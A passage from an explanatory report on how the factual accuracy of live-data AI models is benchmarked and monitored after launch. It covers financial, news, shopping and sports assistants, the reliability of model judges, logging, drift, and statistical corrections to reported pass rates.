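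The judge was less reliable on these questions, agreeing with human graders on about 91.5% of answers about current values in global markets, compared with about 97% for historical ones. Errors by the judge could easily account for a gap of two or three points between chatbots.

The most useful result for data feeds is a comparison between two products that both use the language model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's own website relied on general web search, while Tencent's YuanBao also had a plugin that supplied financial data directly:

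| Kind of question | DeepSeek website | YuanBao with the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | 37.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple historical values | 35.2% | 40.3% |
| Complex historical questions | 14.0% | 13.9% |

The plugin may not explain the whole gain, because the two products probably differ in other ways, such as their search engines. But the gain was by far the largest for current values, as one would expect if it came from structured data. Even with the plugin, the product got nearly a third of current values wrong. Across the products, some errors came from using web search when a plugin was available, or from confusing opening and closing prices.

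The researchers waited until the markets had closed so that the gold answers would not change. This also removed most of the difficulty of live prices. Free websites often show share prices about 15 minutes late, which is a serious error at midday but makes no difference in the evening.

*LiveSearch*, the second test, has much newer models. Its gold answers come from a professional data service, and a program looks them up again every day. The researchers left out values that change by the minute, because two lookups on the same day would disagree. Six models answered questions in Chinese about shares, funds, indices and interest rates, using only web search:

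| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

The models' ranking means little, because only about six questions would separate first place from last on a typical day's test of about 110. The scores also understate how well the models handle ordinary questions, because the researchers removed types of question that every model had answered correctly in a trial.

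The models more often failed because they found a number that fitted a slightly different definition than because they searched too little, which was rare. For a Hong Kong share that seldom trades, the latest trading session is the last day anyone bought or sold it, but the models reported a later day with no trades. For China's two-year government bond yield, some gave 1.247% from a secondary website instead of the official 1.2439%.

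Wang, Zhao and colleagues also compared results for the same 85 questions two days apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on each day, but 11 of its right answers had become wrong and 11 wrong ones right. Six of the 11 new errors were on questions whose gold answer hadn't changed, so changes in the data can't explain all of the new errors. Each model answered each question only once per day, so some of the variation may be chance.

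These models had no access to the data service behind the gold answers. Giving them access would show how much a feed helps current models, but the researchers leave that experiment for later.

### Weather, transport and other public data

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the stored query to subjects that have no convenient data service. For each of 320 questions in Chinese, a program opens an official website and extracts the reference answer while the assistant is working on its reply. The questions include 40 on weather and the environment, 28 on sport and 18 on transport.

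Eight models with web search took the test every day from 10 to 15 January 2026. Doubao-Seed-1.8 did best, answering 46.5% of questions correctly over the six days. Claude 4.5 got 43.0%, GPT-5.2 got 41.0% and Gemini 3 Pro got 37.3%. The main results give accuracy by date and difficulty but not by subject, so they don't show how the models did on weather or transport.

About 20% of the failures came from trusting the short extracts on a search results page without opening the website. Another 20% involved dates. One question was about exhibitions starting "this month" at the museum of a city where an institute had opened on 28 October 2025. The model correctly identified the city as Shenzhen, then searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although it was January 2026.

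Qwen3-235B got 16.0% of questions right with a general prompt and 30.6% when the researchers told it to work out relative dates and to keep past dates separate from the current one. A feed assistant can avoid many date errors by having a program fill in the date range before the assistant queries the data.

The gold answers can also be wrong. About 5% of the lookup programs needed repair during the test because websites had changed. A repair starts when a program crashes or returns something empty or obviously invalid, so a plausible wrong answer could go unnoticed. In the paper's example, a lookup on 31 October finds no performances at Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts on 1 November, and a lookup the next day finds three for the same date. One of the dates may be a misprint, but a page that hadn't fully loaded could also explain the difference.

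None of these tests covers live vote counts.

### Shopping

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a test of "product accuracy", the percentage of recommended products that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. Published scores for the shopping feature conflict. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported 64%, compared with 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search. Search Engine Journal reported 52%, with the same figure for ChatGPT Search.

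Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT states a wrong price. If a user wants a laptop for under $1,000 and the assistant lists one at $900 that really costs $950, the laptop still meets the requirement. A product with a correct price fails if it is the wrong colour. The questions were difficult, with many requirements each. If a product has a 91.5% chance of meeting each of five requirements independently, it will meet all five only 64% of the time. OpenAI warns that the feature may get prices and availability wrong, but doesn't say how often.

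### Same-day news and false premises

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere tested six chatbots on news that was usually less than a day old (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Over 14 days, they used a language model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages. Each question had five options, and the chatbots could search the web.

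The researchers then altered some of the English questions so that each contained a small factual error. One asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure was 53%, but it came from a different organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered questions had a sixth option, "insufficient information". Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) summarises the results:

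| Chatbot | Correct, normal questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first column covers all six languages, while the others cover only 100 English questions per chatbot. The fall is still real, because the four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions from the same four days, but its size depends on the grading. In the Project 2025 example, a chatbot that chose 53% had the right number but did not notice that the name was wrong. Claude often noticed the mistake but still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary conversation, its explanation might have warned the user.

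The scores above 90% say little about accuracy on a structured feed, for several reasons:

- The answers didn't change during the test. A figure in a morning article was still the right answer that evening, whereas a match score can change while the model is writing.
- The options helped. In a trial on one day in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. A chatbot with an out-of-date figure may realise its mistake if the figure isn't among the options, but someone asking for a score doesn't supply a list.
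- The errors were of a different kind. About 71% came from failing to find a suitable page or from using one with different details. A feed assistant doesn't have to choose between news sites, but it can read the wrong row or write the wrong query.

Accuracy on a feed could therefore be higher or lower than in the audit. The result on false premises is more likely to apply to feeds, because a fan who last saw the score ten minutes ago may well ask why Osei is winning after Keller has taken the lead. A program could compare that assumption with the record before the model answers, which is much easier than checking it against the web.

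### The results side by side

*LiveSearch* is the only test in this table that used recent models, and it gave them web search instead of a feed. The percentages can't be compared between rows because the questions and grading differ.

| Test | Data | Date of test or publication | Models | Result | Does it describe current models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Saved web pages and simulated data services | 2024 | GPT-4 | 34% alone, 44% with basic retrieval | No, far too old |
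| MARS-Bench | Saved play-by-play text | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22 others | Best score for retrieving facts: 87.1 out of 100 | No |
| DSQABench | Live football database | 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% and 76.2% on single values | No |
| FinSearchComp | Web search, some with financial plugins | August 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5-Thinking and 19 others | Best score on current global values: 87.3% | No |
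| OpenAI's shopping test | Retail websites | November 2025 | Shopping version of GPT-5 mini | 64% or 52% of products met the requirements | No |
| Zhou and colleagues' test | Official websites, through web search | January 2026 | Doubao-Seed-1.8, GPT-5.2 and six others | Best score: 46.5% | Only roughly, as newer models have replaced these |
| Stanford audit | Same-day news, through web search | February 2026 | Six chatbots, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5 | 69% to 95.6% on multiple choice, 19% to 70% with a false premise | Only roughly, for the same reason |
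| *LiveSearch* | Daily financial values, through web search | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and four others | 70.9% to 76.7% | Yes, but not with a feed |

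## How is accuracy measured after launch?

After launch, users choose the questions, so testers can't prepare the answers in advance as they can before launch, and the right answer may change before anyone checks it. Suppose a fan complains at 17:00 that the assistant gave the wrong break-point count for Keller v Osei at 15:42. The match is over by then, and the feed shows only the final totals. Finding out whether the answer was wrong, and why, requires a record of what the assistant read and when.

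### What to log

A useful record of that answer might look like this:

```
{
  "reply_id": "a81f",
  "question": "who has converted more break points?",
  "query": "break_points_won, both players, Keller v Osei",
  "read_at": "15:42:33",
  "result": { "recorded_at": "15:42:10", "Keller": 3, "Osei": 2 },
  "answer": "Keller leads by three to two.",
  "shown_at": "15:42:39"
}
```

The feed's history shows that Osei's third conversion arrived three seconds after the assistant's lookup, so the error came from the delay, not from the query or the model.

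Each part of the record helps to separate one cause from another:

| What the system saves | What a reviewer can tell from it |
|---|---|
| The question and earlier messages | Whether the answer addressed what the user meant |
| The query | Whether the assistant looked up the right player and statistic |
| The snapshot and tool results | Whether a wrong value came from the data or from the model |
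| The instructions the model had | Whether a rule was missing or the model ignored it |
| The times | Whether the value was already out of date |
| The answer as displayed | Whether a later step changed the wording |

Chen and colleagues record most of this for Alibaba's Sports Agent: the question, the answer, and a trace of the plans, instructions, tool calls and results in between. To protect users, they analyse the records without account details or persistent identifiers. This makes it harder to find the record behind a complaint, but a reference number on each reply, like the `reply_id` above, would solve that without identifying anyone.

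A sample drawn only from the language model's logs would miss every answer that came from a template, stored text or a cache. In Match Chat, more than half of the traffic gets a template or stored text, and a two-second cache gives some users a reply written for someone else.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that a model's good public test score is too little evidence for judging the system a bank builds around it. The paper calls for step-by-step records, expert review and continued monitoring.

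### Four ways to look for errors

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People grade a sample | Most kinds of error, including misleading omissions | Rare errors, and errors in the feed unless the graders have a second source |
| A model judge grades every answer | Answers that contradict the logged data | Errors in the feed, and the wrong answers that it mistakenly passes |
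| The team replays old questions | Damage from an update to the model, instructions or database | New kinds of question, and delays in the live feed |
| Users complain | Errors that users can see for themselves, such as a late score | Errors that users believe |

People are the best judges of whether an answer would mislead someone, but they can read only a small part of the traffic. If one answer in 1,000 names the wrong player, a random sample of 200 answers has an 18% chance of including at least one of these errors. Graders can find more errors by sampling extra answers from riskier groups, as long as they give those answers less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

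A team that grades only the first message in each conversation can miss a drop in accuracy later on. *Flippi* (2025), a paper on a shopping assistant, reports that one of the assistant's components handled 98.7% of first messages correctly but only 84.0% of fifth messages.

A model judge can grade every answer, but the results depend on which model is used. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges by reversing the order of two answers. The smallest model changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the strongest ones did so in 12% to 15%. If a team replaces its judge mid-season, measured accuracy may jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. The team can check for this by having both judges grade the same few hundred saved answers.

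Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. When several copies of one Qwen3 model voted, the correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide about as much information as 1.04 independent votes (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95)).

Judges can also be too strict. The one in the *Flippi* paper gave the same component 89.5%, while people gave it 92.3%. The only way to tell is to compare the judge's grades with people's. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, did this by having two research assistants label 500 chats without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with them at least 85% of the time on every measure. However, the measures included things like the customer's mood, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about factual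 grading.

Replaying a question with the saved snapshot tests whether the new version of the system still handles the same data correctly. Replaying it with the live feed also tests the lookup, but the team then needs a new gold answer unless the correct one never changes. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, published 480 run records with the details others need to reproduce them. A single changed answer is weak evidence that an update had an effect, because a model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next without any update.

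Complaints are the easiest accuracy data to collect and the hardest to interpret. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a retail sales assistant called Javo. An audit found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its turns, compared with 0.56% for a rival assistant. There were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 with no assistant, so nobody could have told from the complaint rate that Javo made unsupported claims.

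Wimbledon fans quickly caught the errors in Catch Me Up, but many of them already knew Emma Raducanu's ranking. People usually ask an assistant something because they don't know the answer, so they are less likely to notice an error.

### What the 92.83% figure measures

The Match Chat paper reports an "answer accuracy" of 92.83% in its abstract and describes the same figure as a pass rate in its results section. Two annotators used the data feeds to write 544 questions with gold answers, and a model judge assessed Match Chat's replies. The judge passed 505 (92.83%), and the other 39 questions went to fallbacks.

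Baughman and colleagues chose the judge's pass mark of 80 out of 100 after several experiments. A lower pass mark would have raised the published accuracy for the same answers.

The first correction is for the number of questions. Another 544 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result, and the usual 95% margin is:

```
1.96 × √(0.9283 × 0.0717 / 544) = 0.022, or 2.2 points either way
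```

That gives a range of about 90.7% to 95.0%. The margin accounts only for chance variation in which questions the annotators wrote, not for fans asking different kinds of question or for mistakes by the judge.

The second correction is for the judge, and it can be much larger. A judge passes most right answers and some wrong ones, so:

```
pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers passed
          + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed
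```

Rearranging this gives the accuracy:

```
accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed)
         / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)
```

Statisticians have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. Baughman and colleagues don't report how often their judge was right, so the judge rates in this table are illustrative:

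| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | True accuracy before filtering | Wrong answers among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 8% | 95% | 0.4% |
| 97% | 30% | 94% | 2% |
| 99% | 50% | 87% | 7% |
| 96% | 75% | 85% | 12% |

In the second row, for example, about 510 of the 544 answers would be right and 34 wrong. The judge would pass 495 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, 505 in total. In the third row, 475 would be right and 69 wrong, and the judge would pass 470 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, again 505 in total. The published figure would therefore be the same in both cases.

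The first row resembles the GPT-5.2 judge that caught 91.6% of planted errors in answers about meetings. The last row is close to a result from *Beyond Consensus* (2025), in which models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by school students. The models recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Comparing a break-point count with a feed is easier than judging feedback on code, so Match Chat's judge was probably better than those models.

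The correction becomes unreliable when a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, if the judge passed 97% of right answers instead of 96%, the estimated accuracy would drop from 85% to 81%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises first checking the gap between the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers, and treating every estimate more cautiously when that gap is small.

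To use the formula in practice, IBM would need people to grade some answers so it could measure the judge's two rates. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin for the second and third rows would grow from 2.2 points to about six, because the rates would be uncertain. Having people grade all 544 answers might be simpler, since most are a single sentence. By the formulas of Lee and colleagues, when true accuracy is 93%, a judge must be right about 95% of the time on both right and wrong answers to give a more precise estimate than the same amount of human grading used directly.

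Even a perfect estimate would cover only some of the replies fans see. In live use, a similar judge withholds answers that fail, so the last column of the table is a better guide to the model's published answers than the third. If the model handles half of all questions and 92.83% of its answers pass, the passing answers make up about 46% of replies. The rest are templates, stored text and fallbacks, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy. The gold answers also came from the feeds, so the test couldn't detect when a feed was late or wrong.

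The team can track the share of answers the live judge rejects each day without grading any answers itself. If that share rose from 7% to 15%, the team would know to investigate. IBM gave no new accuracy figure when it announced the enhanced Match Chat in June 2026.

### Eight weeks of falling accuracy

A single accuracy figure can also go out of date. Drift is a gradual change in questions, data or models that lowers the accuracy of an unchanged system. It affected an early version of Alibaba's Sports Agent, which launched in mainland China in June 2026. That version's instructions were largely fixed, and the team repaired them by hand. Its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over eight weeks.

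Chen and colleagues give three causes:

- **The questions changed.** During the playoffs, users mostly asked about results and statistics. In the off-season, they asked about trades, new players and team changes. The share of questions suited to the database fell from about 63% to 43%, but the assistant's rules for choosing a source still reflected the earlier mix.
- **The data changed.** The 100 or more changed fields left old example queries out of date.
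- **The models changed.** A new model may follow the same instructions differently.

The paper doesn't divide the fall between these causes, but the shift away from the database could explain at most half of it if accuracy within each group of questions stayed the same. Suppose the assistant first answered every database question correctly. To average 88% overall, it must have got about 68% of the others right. Moving 20% of the questions from the first group to the second would lower the average to 81.5%, which is half of the fall.

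With a finer breakdown by topic, changes in what people asked could explain more of the fall in accuracy. Questions about trades and other transfers rose from 3.4% of the total to 32.1%. That rise could account for the whole fall if the assistant got only 44% of those questions right, compared with 90% of all others. Accuracy figures for each topic would show whether this happened, and any team that tracks weekly accuracy should keep them.

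How many answers would someone have to grade to notice such a fall? The usual standard is a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

```
answers per week = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.88 − 0.75)²
                 ≈ 136
```

So 136 graded answers in the first week and 136 in the last would probably be enough. That is a manageable job for one person, but smaller falls need far more:

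| Accuracy falls from 88% to | Answers to grade in each week |
|---|---|
| 75% | 136 |
| 80% | 325 |
| 85% | 2,030 |
| 86% | 4,430 |

If accuracy fell evenly, it would drop by about two points a week, so a weekly sample of 136 would be unlikely to reveal the decline after the first week. Combining samples from several weeks makes the decline easier to detect. Testing every week also raises the risk of false alarms, because seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one.

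An imperfect judge makes a drop in accuracy harder to detect. If the judge marks 97% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones as correct, a drop from 88% to 75% shows up as a drop from 89% to 80%. Detecting it takes about 265 answers a week, nearly twice as many as with perfect grading.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Knowing that accuracy has fallen doesn't tell the team what to fix. Chen and colleagues built a system that investigates individual errors in these steps:

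1. **Check the claims.** A model splits the answer into claims, separates the central ones from the minor ones, and compares them with each piece of logged evidence in turn. The assistant's own statements don't count as evidence. A second step combines the findings into a score, and a program corrects the score if it doesn't fit them.
2. **Establish the facts.** Matching the log shows only that an answer is faithful. In the published cases, the system also checked several online sources to find the correct answer, which then stayed fixed for the rest of the investigation.
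3. **Repeat the question.** The system asks it again in new sessions. The error counts as repeated if the new answer makes a related claim that still conflicts with the facts, even if the wrong number is different.
4. **Test a corrected query.** The system proposes a change to the original query and predicts what both versions will return. It then runs them side by side without altering the database.
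5. **Assign the fault.** The system looks for the earliest step that explains the error and recommends a repair.

The predictions in step 4 make it harder to invent an explanation after seeing the result. The old query has to reproduce the original error (920 wins in the Kobe Bryant case), and the new one has to return the predicted value (836 wins). If either number is unexpected, the system has to revise its explanation or look further back. Even a successful test isn't conclusive, because the correction might change more than one thing.

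The repair depends on what the model had in front of it when it made the mistake:

| What the trace shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The model ignored a rule in its instructions | Train the model, or have a program enforce the rule |
| No general instruction covered the problem | The instructions for all questions |
| The right skill loaded but lacked a rule | The content of that skill |
| The right skill existed but didn't load | The conditions for loading it |
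| A skill loaded and misled the model | Narrow, merge or remove the skill |
| No usable data existed, or the judge was wrong | No change to the instructions |

The last row is easy to overlook, but a team that treats every low score as an error by the assistant will add rules to the assistant in response to the judge's mistakes.

The system changes Sports Agent's instructions only after several separate cases point to the same repair, and it changes the general instructions only if the problem affects several types of question. A separate model reviews the proposed edit, and the system tests it by replaying questions that weren't used to write it. The edit has to improve the score by more than the normal variation between runs. If the edit only removes a redundant rule, the score can stay the same or fall by no more than that variation. People still review code and carry out releases.

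Waiting for more cases reduces the risk of overreacting to chance, but it leaves a known error in place. A wrong share price might justify an immediate fix after the first report.

### Accuracy after the repairs

Between June and September 2026, the team upgraded Sports Agent with new instructions and a better model for writing queries. It compared the old and new versions on 500 questions, 400 from its own collection and 100 that an AI system wrote about each day's popular topics. A model judge scored the central facts in each answer out of 100:

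| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness score | 75.8 | 86.3 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 240.8 | 621.5 |
| Average response time | 26.4 s | 15.5 s |

The gain of 10.5 points is too large to be due to chance in which questions the team chose. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the margin of error would be only about five points either way, even if every answer had scored either 0 or 100.

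The judge is a bigger concern. The new answers were more than two and a half times as long as the old ones, and *When the Judge Changes* found that some judges favour answers with harmless padding. That test compared pairs of answers, whereas Alibaba's judge scored facts, so the effect may be small here. But even slightly more lenient judging of one version can create an apparent gain. Suppose two versions are both right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 97% of right answers from each. If it passes 30% of the old version's wrong answers and 50% of the new version's, the new version will appear four points better.

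Fiedler found a real case of this problem in multiple-choice biology questions. One judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, passing the right ones only 9 percentage points more often. For the other model, the gap was 38 points. Applying the same correction to both models would therefore be a mistake. Alibaba could rule out this problem by having people grade a sample of answers from each version.

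The three figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that accuracy fell and then recovered. The 88% and 75% come from live use, where the mix of questions was changing, while the 86% comes from a fixed set of questions with different scoring. Chen and colleagues don't report weekly live accuracy after the upgrade, so it isn't clear whether the drift stopped.

The team also tested 30 successive versions of the instructions on another fixed set of questions. The score rose from 78.2 for the first version to a peak of 89.5 for the 19th, and ended at 89.0. Some versions scored lower than the one before, because a fix for one type of question could worsen answers to another. The last 11 updates produced no overall gain on this test, although they may have helped with newer questions that it didn't include.

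That score measures more than accuracy. Readability, relevance and consistency make up 30% of it, and the other 70% includes expressiveness as well as correctness and faithfulness. A version could score higher because its sentences are better, even if its facts are the same.

The share of users who came back exactly a week after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October, after the upgrade, as in July. But July is in the basketball off-season and a new season began in October, so the increase is only weak evidence of better accuracy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

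### Who checked the results

Both main cases were reported by the companies that built the systems, with IBM staff writing the Match Chat paper and Alibaba staff the Sports Agent report. Neither includes an outside audit of live answers. The companies have the logs such an audit would need, but they also have an interest in good results.

Operators in customer service have published similar reports, and some relied on human reviewers:

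- *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes experts who reviewed 747 customer-support interactions. They found at least one error in 25.9% of those in the comparison group and 9.3% of those with a newly trained assistant. Critical errors were much rarer, at 0.7% of 722 interactions, or about five. The company continued expert review for about five weeks after launch and recorded no operational incidents, but a wrong answer needn't cause an incident.
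- *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) compares two live systems, with 1,508 sessions from each. Reviewers judged 89.52% of the new system's sessions accurate and 79.00% of the old one's. The sampling margin on the difference is only about 2.6 points. However, customers reached the two systems by different routes, so one system may have received easier questions.

In finance, *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) covers 15 deployments over about 11 months. The builder chose them from more than 150 clients, partly because their data was in good order, and describes the results as production evidence rather than controlled proof. The paper reports that cleaning up the companies' data took more effort than the AI models did. An assistant that does well with these clients might do much worse with one whose records are disorganized.

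In 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? ran an independent test of the free versions of five AI tools. It asked them 15 personal finance questions, and its own researchers graded the answers. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. These scores are average marks, so 67% does not mean that 67% of the answers were right.

When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist and Copilot gave inaccurate rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews also quoted capital gains tax rates that had been outdated since October 2024. These errors resemble those of assistants with live data, but the tools relied on general web search rather than a feed of savings rates, so their scores can't show how accurate a feed-based assistant would have been.

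Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that its own tests with search switched on gave different results. Google's objection matters most for the ranking, because each question contributes up to 6.7 points to a tool's score, so two very good or very bad answers could account for the whole nine-point gap between first and last. The small sample doesn't make individual errors, such as an invented savings product, any less serious.
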